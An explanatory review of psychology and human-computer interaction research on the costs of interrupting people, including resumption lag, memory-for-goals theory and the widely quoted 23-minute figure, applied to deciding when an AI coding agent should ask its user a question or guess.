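# Measured costs of interrupting people and what they imply for AI agents' check-ins

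## What counts as an interruption when an agent checks in

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a multi-step task on a person's behalf. It reads files, writes code, runs commands or fills in forms, and reports when it has finished. Its instructions are rarely complete, and when it finds a gap it can either guess and carry on or stop and ask. Asking takes some attention from the person who must answer, who has often turned to other work. Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction have long studied people interrupted in this way, mostly by telephones, e-mail and cockpit alarms. Their measurements are a starting point for deciding when an agent's question is worth asking.

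Suppose a developer has asked a coding agent to add a daily sales report to her company's software, and she is writing a client proposal while it works. The agent needs to group orders by business day, but she hasn't specified which time zone defines one. The database stores times in UTC, the international reference time, so an order that a customer in New York places at 9 p.m. on Tuesday is dated Wednesday. The agent posts the question in its window, a notification sounds, and the agent stops working until she answers.

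This message is a *check-in*, which is any message in which an agent asks a person for input during a task. More specifically, it is a *clarifying question*, which asks for missing information about what the person wants. The other common kind is the *permission prompt*, which asks the person to approve a proposed action, such as deleting an old table from the database. A progress note that needs no reply is not a check-in, though it may trigger the same notification sound.

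An *interruption* is the suspension of one task for another, with the intention of returning to the first. The *primary task* is the work a person was doing when the interruption came, here the proposal. It need not be the more important task, and the sales report may well be worth more to the company. *Preparing to resume an interrupted task* (Trafton, Altmann and colleagues, 2003) uses "primary" in the same way and leaves open which task is more urgent. *The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human–Computer Interaction Design* (McFarlane and Latorella, 2002) adopts a wider definition of interruption, "the process of coordinating abrupt changes in people's activities", which would also cover a developer who drops the proposal for good. The narrower definition suits the measurements better, since most of them concern returning to the first task.

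Research on interruptions goes back at least to 1927, when Bluma Zeigarnik, a student of the psychologist Kurt Lewin, published work on how people remember tasks they had to break off. Practical interest grew in places such as airliner cockpits and warship control rooms, where losing track of a task can have grave consequences. McFarlane and Latorella describe both settings, along with a 1990s US Navy research system that more closely resembles an AI agent checking in. Its designers kept adding software aids that ran in the background and gave advice. Each aid was useful, but each was also another possible source of interruption. McFarlane and Latorella concluded that an intelligent agent must interrupt its user before it can communicate with them. Other researchers used stopwatches and logging software to study interruptions in ordinary offices.

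### The timeline of one check-in

Trafton and colleagues described an interruption as a timeline of five events: the primary task begins, an alert occurs, the interrupting task begins, the interrupting task ends, and the primary task resumes. Trafton and Monk later organised their review of the field, *Task Interruptions*, around the same timeline. Here is the timeline for the developer, with one event added at the end and invented clock times.

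| Time | Event | Stretch that begins here |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14:00 | The notification sounds | Interruption lag |
| 10:14:06 | She turns to the agent's window | Reading and answering |
| 10:14:50 | She sends the answer, "New York" | Resumption lag |
| 10:15:02 | She types the next word of the proposal | Work below her usual speed |
| 10:15:20 | She is writing at full speed again | Normal work |

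The *interruption lag* is the time between the alert and the moment the person turns to the interrupting task. Office workers tend to spend it reaching a stopping point, and they can also use it to prepare to resume their work. Trafton and colleagues distinguish two ways of preparing: memorizing what one was about to do, and going over what one was just doing. There is less to memorize if the alert comes at a *breakpoint*, a moment between two units of a task when the person has less to hold in memory. The developer has little to remember if the notification sounds as she finishes a section of the proposal, but in the middle of a sentence she may be holding the second half of an argument in her head.

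The design of the check-in largely determines how long this lag can be. A dialogue box that blocks the whole screen leaves her no time, while a line of text in another window can wait until she finishes her paragraph. Waiting disrupts her work on the proposal less, but the agent is idle until she answers, unless some other part of the job does not depend on the answer.

An alert does not always lead to an interruption. In Latorella's model, which McFarlane and Latorella set out, the interrupting task never gets done if the person fails to notice the alert, notices it but misses its significance, or understands it and decides not to respond. In all three cases the developer keeps writing while the agent waits. In the third, she still has to take her mind off the proposal long enough to work out what the sound means. Latorella calls that momentary shift of attention distraction and treats it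 separately from the disturbance of fitting in the new task.

To answer a check-in, the developer has to reconstruct the task she delegated, which most laboratory interruptions don't require. She wrote her instructions some time ago, and the agent has since made choices that she has not seen. Before she can name a time zone, she has to recall what the report is for and who will read it, and perhaps look up which zone the finance department uses. She in effect resumes the delegated task for a moment before she resumes her proposal. In a typical experiment, participants practise the interrupting task's few simple rules beforehand, so they have no half-forgotten assignment to reconstruct. Measurements of the return to the primary task therefore omit this work, and an estimate of the disruption a question causes has to add it separately.

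The *resumption lag* is the time between the end of the interrupting task and the first action on the primary task, during which the person works out where they were and what comes next. In laboratory tasks it usually lasts seconds. Experimenters like this measure partly because its end is easy to observe, as when a participant clicks or types. But the person may not have fully recovered by then. A developer, for example, may type one word and then scroll up to reread the page. A study that reports only the resumption lag misses any slowness that remains after it. For this reason, Altmann and Trafton (2007), in *Timecourse of recovery from task interruption*, timed the first ten responses after each interruption instead of only the first.

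### Resumption lag and return time

In the table, the developer goes straight back to her proposal. Suppose instead that after answering the agent at 10:14:50, she sees an e-mail from a colleague, replies to it, looks up a figure for him, and reopens the proposal at 10:33:00. She types the next word fifteen seconds later.

*Return time* is the time away from the primary task, including any other work done in between. It was 56 seconds in the first version of the story and a little over 19 minutes in the second, although the agent's question took 44 seconds to read and answer in both. Finding her place also took about the same time, 12 seconds in the first version and 15 in the second.

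If we counted the resumption lag from the end of the agent's question, it would include the time spent on the e-mail. This problem does not arise in a typical laboratory experiment, because the software brings back the primary task as soon as the interrupting task ends. At a desk, the lag in the laboratory sense starts only when the person turns back to the primary task.

Field researchers usually measure the longer interval. For *No Task Left Behind?* (2005), Mark, Gonzalez and Harris shadowed 24 employees of a company that provided information technology and accounting services, and noted to the second when each activity started and stopped. When someone left a piece of work and resumed it the same day, the researchers recorded how long the person had been away from it, whatever they had done in between. Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) looked more closely at this time away, which they call a chain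 of diversions, and at how computer users return to a suspended task.

People easily confuse the two quantities, partly because everyday language has one phrase for both. When a Gallup interviewer asked Gloria Mark how long people need "to get back to work" after an interruption, she gave the time until they resumed the same piece of work, and added that they usually turn to other tasks first. A listener who misses the addition will take the figure for time spent recovering. In the second version of the story, the developer went back to work within moments of answering the agent, but not to the proposal.

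It is harder than the definitions suggest to tell how much of the 19 minutes the agent caused. Without the notification, she might not have looked at her inbox that morning, in which case part of the detour is a consequence of the agent's question. But she might have looked at 10:20 anyway, and her reply to her colleague was work that somebody presumably needed. Return time can't separate these possibilities because it counts the whole absence, so it may overstate the loss. The resumption lag understates it by leaving out every detour, including those the question set off.

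### Watching, busy or away

The timeline assumes that the user was doing something else, but she may not have been. How much a check-in disrupts her depends a lot on what she was doing.

She may be watching the agent, as many developers do. Respondents to the survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) described following the agent's output and stepping in when it strayed from what they had asked for, and they also wanted it to pause on its own at certain points. For a user who is watching, the sales report is the primary task. The question about time zones is part of that task, so she already has the context in mind and can answer without setting other work aside. By the definition above, this is hardly an interruption. A manager whom Mark and colleagues observed made the same distinction. He called it an "interaction" when someone came to him about the work he was already doing,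 and a "disruption" when it pulled him over to different work. A question can still break a user's train of thought if she is reading the agent's code closely, but she loses little. Watching the agent takes up more of her attention, and does so whether or not the agent asks anything.

The developer may be busy with other work, as in the example. McFarlane and Latorella foresaw this arrangement, in which a person delegates a task to software and starts or resumes another activity while it runs in the background. Alerts spare people from monitoring the software constantly, but also interrupt them. The same is true of a coding agent's check-ins. The developer can write her proposal because she trusts the agent to call her when it needs her.

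Most experiments reproduce only the busy user's situation. The experimenter gives a participant a primary task, interrupts it with another, and measures the effect on the first. Without a suspended task, there is no resumption lag to measure. The office study is similarly limited, because Mark and colleagues analyzed only interruptions from outside the piece of work at hand, which they considered more likely to do harm. So neither the experimental figures nor the office figures apply to a developer who was looking at the agent's window when the question appeared.

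The user may also be at lunch, asleep, or in a meeting with her laptop shut. The question then takes none of her attention until she comes back, and by that time she may be between tasks anyway. But the agent's work is delayed. If she starts a long job at six in the evening and the agent stops with a question at five past, she finds only five minutes of work done in the morning. How much the delay matters depends on the deadline. If a notification reaches her phone at dinner, however, it does interrupt her, and dinner is the primary task.

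The length of a job strongly affects whether the user is watching, busy with other work, or away when the agent checks in. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) said that on production software they usually delegated small, well-bounded tasks, which take an agent between a few dozen seconds and a minute. Hardly anyone can become absorbed in other work in that time. For prototypes, and among the most experienced users, some runs lasted 15 to 25 minutes, which is long enough. The title of *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes the runs in between well. A user can also go from watching to busy to away during one job, and an agent that sees only its own window can't directly tell which.

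### The cost of asking and the cost of guessing

Any rule for choosing between asking and guessing has to compare the drawbacks of each. When the agent asks, the busy developer spends time reading and answering the question, takes time to resume her work (the resumption lag), and then works more slowly. She may also make mistakes in the proposal because she lost her place, and a day full of such interruptions can be a strain in itself. She bears this burden every time the agent asks, even when it would have guessed correctly.

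The second is how much rework or harm a wrong guess causes. Suppose the agent assumes UTC. If the developer notices the next morning, she loses a few minutes having it change a line and rerun the report. If the finance department has used the report for a month, someone must find and correct every figure that drew on it. And if the software also uses the business day to decide when a payment is late, some customers have paid charges they did not owe. The company can refund the money, but rerunning the program will not restore the customers' trust. If the agent skips a permission prompt, it is guessing that the user would have approved, and if it is wrong, the old table may be gone with no copy.

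A correct guess does no harm, so the comparison between asking and guessing also depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong. The user's situation affects both how disruptive a question is and how much harm a wrong guess does. A user who is watching can answer with little disruption, and she is also likely to catch a wrong guess within seconds, before anything builds on it. When she is away, the agent can go wrong for hours. A wrong guess may also interrupt the busy developer later, because she may have to stop other work when the error comes to light, and fixing it may take more effort than answering a question about time zones.

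## Seconds lost and errors made in laboratory tasks

The developer in the example took 12 seconds to find her place in the proposal after she answered the agent. That figure is invented, and it would be too high for most laboratory tasks. Psychologists who interrupt students at computer games and puzzles usually find that the students take at most a few extra seconds to act when they return to the task. In some tasks, though, people lose almost no time but resume in the wrong place, an error that timing alone does not detect. Much of this work tests one theory of why returning to a task takes effort.

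### The memory-for-goals theory

*Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002) treats goals as ordinary memories, which people forget and mix up. A "goal" here is a person's mental representation of something she intends to do, such as finishing a sentence about delivery dates. The paper rejects the idea, often assumed by earlier theorists, that the mind keeps its goals in a stack with the newest on top. In a stack, the next goal would be available again, intact, once a person dealt with the top one, so going back to an interrupted task would be easy.

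In their theory every goal has an *activation*, a number for how readily it comes to mind. When the developer asks herself what she was doing, the goal with the highest activation at that moment is the one she recalls. They calculate activation, *m*, as

m = ln(n / √T)

where *n* is the number of times she has brought the goal to mind since forming it, and *T* is the time since she formed it. Thinking about the goal raises *n*. If she stops thinking about it, *T* keeps growing while *n* stays where it was, and the activation decays.

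Altmann and Trafton assume that a person who is doing nothing else can bring a goal to mind about ten times a second. So if the developer concentrates for two seconds on the sentence she is about to write, *n* is 20 and *m* is about 2.65. If the agent's question then takes all her attention, the activation of her sentence falls to 1.96 after six seconds and to 1.26 after thirty. It falls as much in the first six seconds as in the next 24 because it drops by the same amount each time *T* quadruples.

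Old goals fade gradually, so several compete at any moment. Altmann and Trafton call the average activation of the strongest competitor the *interference level*. Just after the developer sends her answer, the strongest competitor is probably the goal of answering the agent. If she formed that goal two seconds ago and has thought of nothing else since, its activation is 2.65, well above the 1.26 for her sentence. Activation also fluctuates at random, so the weaker goal sometimes comes to mind anyway, but she can't rely on that.

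She needs a cue, meaning anything she associates with the suspended goal. Noticing the cue adds activation to the goal and can make it more active than competing goals again. The half-written sentence on her screen might do this, but only if she had the sentence and the goal in mind together before she turned away. On this theory, a reminder that she first sees on her return would not help her retrieve the goal.

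It follows that longer interruptions should lengthen the resumption lag, though each added second should matter less as decay slows. A warning should help if the person uses it to rehearse. Two more seconds spent on the sentence would double *n* to 40, and after a thirty-second interruption the goal's activation would still be 1.93, about the same as an unrehearsed goal's after six seconds. Visible cues should also help. An interrupting task that leaves room for rehearsal should do less harm than one that takes all of the person's attention.

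Trafton and Monk consider this simplified equation reasonable only for intervals of up to a few tens of seconds. It may therefore describe how the developer loses track of her sentence, but it is a poor guide to how much she remembers of the sales report, which she delegated much earlier.

### How long people take to resume

Altmann and Trafton (2004), in *Task Interruption*, had 96 students play a planning game in which they sent tanks with limited fuel and munitions to attack destinations. The game disappeared thirty times in an hour of play, and each time the student spent 30 to 45 seconds judging whether objects on a simulated radar screen were friendly or hostile. When the game came back, the software had moved the cursor to a corner and deactivated the window the student had been using, so that neither could serve as a reminder.

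In *Interruptions in the Tower of London Task*, Hodgetts and Jones had 19 students solve a puzzle by moving coloured discs between three pegs to match a target arrangement. The students planned all six moves before making the first. In some trials, a short reasoning problem replaced the puzzle after the third move, such as judging whether "A follows B" is true of the letters AB. In half of these trials, the puzzle first froze for three seconds as a warning.

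Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, asked 12 students to program a simulated video recorder. Every few seconds the recorder disappeared, and the student had to track an erratically moving airplane symbol with the mouse for 3, 8 or 13 seconds.

| Experiment | Usual time for an action | First action after an interruption | Difference |
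|---|---|---|---|
| Altmann and Trafton, tank game | 1.9 s | 3.8 s | 1.9 s |
| Hodgetts and Jones, no warning | 2.31 s | 6.05 s | 3.74 s |
| Hodgetts and Jones, three-second warning | 2.31 s | 3.77 s | 1.46 s |
| Monk and colleagues, video recorder | 0.95 s | 1.55 s | 0.60 s |

The differences in the last column matter most for estimating how much time a question adds, because any action takes some time even without an interruption. The largest difference is about six times the smallest. One likely reason is that students solving the disc puzzle had to remember a planned sequence of moves, whereas the video recorder reappeared with the cursor and selected button unchanged. This is only a guess, because the experiments differ in many other ways.

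Delays of this size may not show up in an overall result. The students' total scores in the tank game varied too much for Altmann and Trafton to see an interpretable trend. Interrupted students did not need significantly more moves to solve the disc puzzle.

In *The Residual Disruption Effect in Interrupted Task Performance*, Monk found that the disruption lasts beyond the first action after an interruption. Altmann and Trafton's 2007 study covered more than 13,000 interruptions, and response times kept falling over the first ten responses, which took about 15 seconds. They think people recover the context of a task piece by piece. The developer in the example typed more slowly than usual for a similar time, 18 seconds.

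### Warnings and reminders

In the disc puzzle, a three-second warning cut the delay in resuming by more than half. During the warning, the students could only look at the frozen puzzle, and according to the theory, people rehearse at such moments. But the students also finished the reasoning problem faster after a warning, so they spent less time away from the puzzle. Hodgetts and Jones doubt that this explains the benefit, because in their second experiment the time spent on the problem was not correlated with the time taken to resume.

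Trafton and colleagues had tested a longer warning in the tank game. Students given eight seconds' notice resumed faster than students given none. According to Trafton and Monk, the students with notice used the time mainly to rehearse their next action, often in terms of a particular value or button on the display.

The advantage shrank as the session went on. People seem to learn how to handle interruptions. In a later experiment that Trafton and Monk describe, students who practised being interrupted became better at resuming, but students who practised only the primary task did not. A developer who has worked beside an agent for months may therefore lose less time per question than these students did, at least in the few seconds after she answers.

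People who can put off an interruption may not use the delay to prepare. In their second experiment, Hodgetts and Jones let 27 students decide when to switch to the reasoning problem by clicking a button that appeared during the puzzle. The students resumed the puzzle no faster than when the problem came without notice. About half the time they clicked at once, on average 1.5 seconds after the button appeared, apparently to get the problem out of the way. In about a third of the trials they waited until the last move. The rules never let them finish the puzzle first, so the experiment can't show whether waiting for a proper breakpoint would have helped.

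The evidence on cues is more mixed. In the 2004 tank experiments, every student got a warning of two, four, six or eight seconds. During the warning, half could still see the game and half saw a blank screen. Altmann and Trafton found no difference between the groups with two or four seconds, a borderline one with six, and a reliable one with eight. That fits the idea that people need several seconds to link their goal to something on the screen. But when they analysed all four experiments together, the effect of the cues fell just short of statistical significance (p = .06). The difference at eight seconds also seems to have arisen because students with a blank screen got slower, whereas the theory implies that the others should have got faster.

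An obvious marker on the display has worked better. Trafton and Monk report a study in which a large red arrow pointing to the site of the last action helped people resume, while a cursor left there was no more useful than no cue. A writing program could likewise mark the developer's last edit conspicuously when she comes back from the agent's window.

### Longer and harder interruptions

In a second experiment with the video recorder, Monk and colleagues stretched the interruptions to as long as 58 seconds. The average resumption lag, in milliseconds, closely followed the curve

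lag = 1032 + 189 ln(d)

where *d* is the length of the interruption in seconds. This gives 1.24 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.52 after 13 seconds and 1.80 after 58. The curve began to level off somewhere between 13 and 23 seconds. It rests on only 11 students, but its shape is the one the theory predicts.

It may also explain why earlier researchers found that the length of an interruption made no difference. Monk and colleagues point to a study by Gillie and Broadbent, who used interruptions of 30 seconds and nearly three minutes. Most of the decay has already happened by 30 seconds. Gillie and Broadbent also compared performance on whole stretches of the task, where a delay of about a second is easy to miss.

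The developer took 44 seconds to read and answer the agent's question. If better wording had halved that time, the curve implies that her resumption lag would have been 0.13 seconds shorter. The rewording would still be worthwhile, but almost entirely because it would save her 22 seconds of reading and answering.

Hodgetts and Jones (2006) used the disc puzzle again and found that people resumed it more slowly after longer interruptions and after more complex ones. According to Monk and colleagues, students did single-digit sums in the simple interruptions and two-digit sums that required carrying in the complex ones.

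A difficult interruption might slow people down in itself, or only because it leaves no room to rehearse the suspended task. In *Does the Difficulty of an Interruption Affect our Ability to Resume?*, Cades, Boehm-Davis and colleagues (2007) compared a task of repeating what one hears with a memory task of keeping track of earlier items in a list. The memory task led to longer resumption lags. Monk and colleagues' third experiment compared an empty pause, the airplane task and a memory task of the same type. More demanding interruptions again led to longer lags, and the effect of an interruption's length depended on how demanding it was. This is what one would expect if people use easy interruptions to keep their place in mind. A permission prompt about a file the developer recognises may leave her room to hold on to her sentence, but the question about time zones probably doesn't, because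 she has to reconstruct a whole assignment to answer it.

Monk and colleagues calculated these lags only from cases in which a student resumed with their usual next step. They excluded the other cases as errors, which in the second experiment made up 2 percent of resumptions after 3-second interruptions and 10 percent after interruptions of 38 or 58 seconds.

### Resuming quickly at the wrong step

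Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, designed a task to study such errors directly. The student repeatedly performs seven steps in order, one for each letter of the word UNRAVEL. Each screen shows a letter and a digit with various features. On step U the student presses one key if a character is underlined and another if it is in italics. On step N she judges whether the letter is near to or far from the start of the alphabet, and on step R whether a character is red or yellow. The other four steps work the same way.

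Anyone who can spell the word knows the order of the steps, so a student who does a step out of order has not forgotten the procedure. But every screen has the features for all seven steps, so she has to remember which one is due. Each of the 14 possible answers has its own key, so a single keypress shows which step she thought she was on. This let Altmann and colleagues distinguish a *sequence error*, doing the wrong step, from a wrong answer on the right step. They judged each step against the one before it, so a student who skipped a step and continued from there made only one sequence error.

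About every six steps, a box appeared and the student had to type a short code into it. This happened 40 times in each student's session, which lasted about half an hour. In the first experiment, 200 students typed four characters, which took 4.4 seconds on average. In the second, another 100 typed two letters, which took 2.8 seconds.

After the 4.4-second interruptions, students did the wrong step 5.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.8 percent on the next few steps. After the 2.8-second interruptions, the rates were 4.3 and 2.0 percent. Wrong answers on the right step did not increase in either experiment, so the students had lost their place but could still apply the rules as well as before. They also hardly slowed down. Their first response took 3.04 seconds after the longer interruptions, compared with the usual 2.73, and there was no measurable delay after the shorter ones.

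Decay alone can't explain this, because the shorter interruption lasted no longer than an ordinary step, which took 2.77 seconds. Altmann and colleagues suggest that while a person attends to one step, activation spreads to the next, so it is ready when its turn comes. Typing a code would stop that spread by taking attention away from the current step.

They explain the lack of hesitation by distinguishing the speed of recall from its accuracy. Speed depends on how active the strongest candidate is, right or wrong, while accuracy depends on how much more active the correct candidate is than the others. A student in this task has gone through all seven steps in roughly the past 20 seconds, so some step always comes to mind promptly. The interruption removes the correct step's advantage in activation, and she presses the key for another step without pausing.

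The same could happen in the developer's proposal. Suppose the agent asks its question while she is working down a list of contract terms. She starts typing as soon as she returns but leaves out the termination clause, sure that she has already written it. By the usual measure, she has resumed quickly. In the first experiment, however, students were more likely after an interruption to repeat the step they had just done than to skip one, while skipping was more common in uninterrupted work. Repeating a step would only make the proposal untidy, but it is more serious when the step is sending a payment.

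Measuring only how much an interruption slows people down can miss almost all of the time lost, because errors also take time to fix. The rise in errors from 1.8 to 5.8 percent amounts to one extra error in every 25 interruptions. If each error took five minutes to find and correct, the average loss would be 12 seconds per interruption, nearly forty times the 0.31 seconds by which the students slowed down. This is a rough calculation: the five minutes are an assumption, and the error rate comes from a task built to produce errors, so neither number applies to office work.

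Most earlier experiments had found the opposite pattern, with long delays and no additional errors. Altmann and colleagues suggest that many of those tasks had richer displays, which let people take a few seconds to work out where they had been. On this view, interruptions tend to cause delays when people can see where they left off and errors when they have to remember it. A developer writing a proposal risks both, because the text is in front of her but her plan for the rest may not be written down.

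### From a seven-letter word to a program

One objection is that these tasks involve far less context than real work. A student in the UNRAVEL task must remember one letter out of seven. A programmer in the middle of fixing a bug may have in mind what several functions do, which explanations she has ruled out and what she meant to try next. If recovering one letter takes seconds, recovering all of this could take much longer.

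Altmann and Trafton suggest that the tank game showed a clearer effect of interruptions than some earlier studies because its players had more to keep in mind. Trafton and Monk review a diary study in which office workers found complex tasks the hardest to return to. On simple tasks, interruptions can speed people up. In an experiment that Trafton and Monk describe, students copied the odd numbers from a list. After an interruption, they were slow on the first number but then worked faster than uninterrupted students.

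Other findings suggest that people remember meaningful material better than their place in an arbitrary sequence. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma, whose work Trafton and Monk summarise, had people read explanatory texts and interrupted them with multiplication problems. Readers who had enough time for each sentence remembered the text as well as readers who were never interrupted, and only those who had to rush remembered less. Oulasvirta and Saariluoma's explanation is that people can move well-understood information into long-term memory within seconds, where an interruption does not disturb it. In *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process*, interrupting people while they gathered information for a choice did not make their choices worse overall. Real documents also stay on the screen, and office workers in one set of observations could tell roughly what they had been doing by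 looking back at their monitors.

Research since 2020 has done more to extend the theory than to settle this question. Later studies still report slower responses and more errors after interruptions. Fluegel (2020) tested the theory's predictions on a somewhat more realistic task, in which students copied numbers from patient charts into a medical database. Trafton and Harrison (2023), in *A memory for goals model of prospective memory*, applied the theory to remembering to do something later. Both tasks are still very different from resuming work on a half-finished program.

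Trafton and Monk are more confident that the laboratory results carry over, because most of the experiments used complex tasks. Their argument is fair for the direction of the effects, such as the benefit of a few seconds' warning, but less convincing for the size of the effects, which varies sixfold among three computer tasks that students learned in a single session. A delay of one to four seconds is plausible for a developer who was copying figures into a table when the agent's question arrived. That estimate is probably too low for a developer who was halfway through working out an argument she had not yet written down, and we can't tell from these experiments by how much.

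## The 23-minute figure and stress among office workers

In laboratory tasks, people usually need only seconds to resume after an interruption. Articles about distraction often put the recovery time at 23 minutes and 15 seconds. That figure comes from careful observation of office workers, but it measures how long they stayed away from a piece of work, and they spent most of that time on other work. If the developer were to lose 23 minutes of concentration whenever her agent asked a question, three questions would take up more than an hour, and the agent should nearly always guess.

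### Where the figure comes from

Gloria Mark gave the 23-minute figure in her interview with Gallup, describing a study that shadowed 36 managers, analysts, developers, engineers and project leaders for three days each. They resumed 81.9 percent of their interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds, with about two other tasks in between.

*No Task Left Behind?*, the best-known paper from this research, gives different numbers. In it, Mark and colleagues reported that 24 workers resumed 77.2 percent of their interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds. *The Nature of Managing Multiple Activities in the Workplace*, the doctoral dissertation of Mark's student and co-author Victor González (Gonzalez y Gonzalez, 2006), is a closer match. He observed 36 workers at two companies and found that they took "about 23 minutes" to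 resume interrupted work, with two other pieces of work in between. He lists *No Task Left Behind?* (2005) among the preliminary reports of his research, so its 24 workers were very probably among his 36. If the other twelve resumed work about as often as the 24, their average was roughly 19 minutes, which suggests that the figure depends on the workplace.

The 23-minute figure does not appear in the 2008 paper that many writers cite for it, Mark, Gudith and Klocke's *The Cost of Interrupted Work*. *The Cost of Interrupted Work* describes a laboratory experiment in which people answered e-mails. The nearest number in it is 22.77 minutes, the average time people took to answer a set of e-mails without interruption. In the other conditions, an experimenter interrupted them about every two minutes, and they needed only about 20 minutes of working time. They could not have finished that quickly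 if each interruption had disrupted their concentration for 23 minutes.

The figure's meaning changed as people repeated it. UC Irvine's *Brain-Based Tips For Sharpening Your Focus*, a short notice of a Forbes article, credits Mark with discovering that people need over 23 minutes "to fully regain focus" on the original task. But Mark told podcast host Cara Capuano in 2023 that people take about 25 and a half minutes to pick up the interrupted project again. In between, they work on another project for about ten minutes, and then on yet another.

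### What the workers did in the meantime

The numbers in the 2005 paper support Mark's explanation. People worked on an average of 2.26 other pieces of work before resuming an interrupted one. They typically stayed with one piece of work for 11 minutes and 4 seconds before they switched or someone interrupted them. Multiplying the two gives 25 minutes, almost the whole return time. The match is partly luck, because the 11-minute average leaves out personal errands and chores such as sorting e-mail, which also filled some of the gaps. Still, it suggests that people didn't struggle for long to concentrate.

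The observers also stopped timing when a person turned back to the interrupted work. If she then stared at the page for five minutes, those minutes were not counted in the 25. The figure therefore can't be the time people take to regain full focus, because it excludes any time they spent refocusing after they returned to the work.

Some of the detours may still have happened because workers lost their place. One worker told Mark and colleagues that people forget what they were working on and do something else until they remember. Another said that he sometimes forgot what he had been testing and tested the same thing again. Workers also found it harder to resume a task when they had opened or closed documents in the meantime, because the screen no longer showed where they had left off. An observer with a stopwatch can record that someone answered two e-mails before returning to a report,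 but can't tell whether she chose to or had forgotten the report.

The average is also a poor guide to a typical interruption. The standard deviation was 54 minutes and 48 seconds, more than twice the average, which means a few very long absences raised the average. For example, nine absences of 10 minutes and one of 2 hours and 44 minutes average 25.4 minutes. Even with roughly 990 resumptions in the study, this much variation gives the average a margin of error of at least three minutes in either direction. The difference between 23:15 and 25:26 could easily be chance, and neither figure is precise to the second.

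The average is also biased in the other direction, because it covers only work that people resumed on the same day. It excludes the 22.8 percent that they left until later or never resumed. A developer who puts her proposal aside to answer an agent and doesn't reopen it until Thursday would not be counted in the average.

An agent's question also differs from most of the interruptions in the study, about half of which were people interrupting themselves. People returned to their work somewhat sooner after an external interruption (22 minutes and 37 seconds) than after interrupting themselves (29 minutes and 1 second), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Many of the interruptions were also longer than a question from an agent, such as the one about time zones, which took the developer 44 seconds. Mark told Gallup that in one analysis the researchers excluded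 every interruption of two minutes or less, because people should be able to resume their work after so short a time.

Return time also doesn't measure how much of an absence the interruption caused. Workers in the 2005 study ended 43 percent of their stretches of work by moving on to something else without being interrupted. Mark told Capuano that when she began measuring in 2003, people spent about two and a half minutes on a screen before switching, and that the average has since fallen to 47 seconds. Not every switch is to a different project, since people may go through several screens for one report. But if the developer would have left her proposal within a few minutes anyway, the agent's question may only have changed when she did so.

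In the 2005 study, people who sat in cubicles next to their teammates could hear when a neighbour was busy, and they often waited until he had finished a phone call before interrupting. More of their stretches of work were interrupted than those of people who sat apart from their team (62.9 percent compared with 49.3 percent), but they stayed with a piece of work two minutes longer on average. Mark and colleagues think this is because their neighbours tended to wait for a breakpoint. An agent that can see only its own window can't time its interruptions this way.

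### What happens after an alert

An agent's check-in reaches the developer as a notification on her computer, and stopwatch studies of interruptions by colleagues and telephones provide little evidence about those notifications. In *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz studied how people respond to such alerts by running logging software for two weeks on the computers of 27 Microsoft employees, including developers, researchers, managers and administrators. The software recorded which windows were open, their size and how much of each was visible. It also recorded switches between windows, mouse and keyboard activity, actions such as saving and pasting, and every e-mail and instant-messaging alert. They collected 2,267 hours of data. The participants did not know that the study was about interruptions.

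On average, an e-mail alert arrived about every 14 minutes and an instant message alert about every 19. If someone switched to the e-mail or messaging program within 15 seconds of an alert, Iqbal and Horvitz assumed that the alert was the reason. They treated later switches as the person's own decision. The log could not show whether someone was reading or daydreaming, so they counted a suspended task as resumed when the person stayed in its application for more than 15 seconds, which is longer than people need to flick past a window.

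Return time in this study has two parts. The first ends when the person goes back to any of the applications she had left, and the second ends when she has settled back into the suspended task.

| | E-mail alert | Instant message alert |
|---|---|---|
| Switched within 15 seconds | 40.8% | 71.0% |
| Time until back in any suspended application | 9 min 33 s | 8 min 0 s |
| Further time until the task resumed, after a quick switch | 16 min 33 s | 10 min 58 s |
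| Further time until the task resumed, after a later switch | 15 min 50 s | 12 min 2 s |

After a quick switch, the two parts add up to about 26 minutes for e-mail and 19 for instant messages. These totals are close to what Mark and her colleagues found with a stopwatch in a different company, although Iqbal and Horvitz counted only time at the computer and defined resumption differently. Again, people spent the time on other activities rather than trying to concentrate. In the first part they mostly dealt with other messages, opening e-mails about seven times as often per minute as just before the alert and sending them almost five times as often. Once in the e-mail program, they evidently went through the rest of their inbox.

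The second part is harder to interpret. People switched between windows about every 25 seconds in this phase, compared with less than once a minute before the alert. Iqbal and Horvitz think people were searching for the right window among several and also needed time to recall what they had been doing. In the interviews, participants said that restoring the context was difficult, particularly when they had left several applications open. But in a log of windows, a person who reads a web page for her next task during those 16 minutes looks much the same as one who is trying to find her place.

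Some tasks were left for much longer. For each alert, Iqbal and Horvitz identified the windows the person had used in the 15 seconds before breaking off. After 27 percent of the alerts, the person had still not resumed work in those windows two hours into the second part. The averages in the table can't include these cases, which would bring the overall average to at least 32 minutes (27 percent of 120) even if everyone else had resumed instantly. The averages presumably cover only the people who came back reasonably soon, or count a return to any window of the suspended application. Either way, they understate how long an alert keeps people from the exact document they were working on.

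People took significantly longer to return to windows that were less than a quarter visible than to those more than three-quarters visible. Several participants said that seeing an unfinished document had reminded them to go back to it. This may not fully explain the difference, because people may also leave a window in view when they mean to return to it soon. Even so, an agent could easily ask its question in a small panel beside the proposal instead of covering the proposal with its own window.

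The time people had already spent on a task also mattered. They typically returned within 5 to 15 minutes to a window they had been using for 5 to 30 minutes. If they had used it for less than five minutes, they had a 10 percent chance of not returning within two hours. So a question that arrives just after the developer opens her proposal may be more likely to make her drop it than one that arrives when she is well into it. This is in tension with the advice to interrupt people at the start of a task because they have less to remember then.

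Readers can easily overestimate how much of this the alerts caused, because all 14 people whom Iqbal and Horvitz interviewed said they habitually checked their e-mail without being prompted. If an alert arrives three seconds before someone would have checked her inbox anyway, it is still counted in this study as the cause of everything she does there. However, the interviews also suggest that people can underestimate the disruption, since participants believed they controlled when they switched but did not realise how long they then stayed away.

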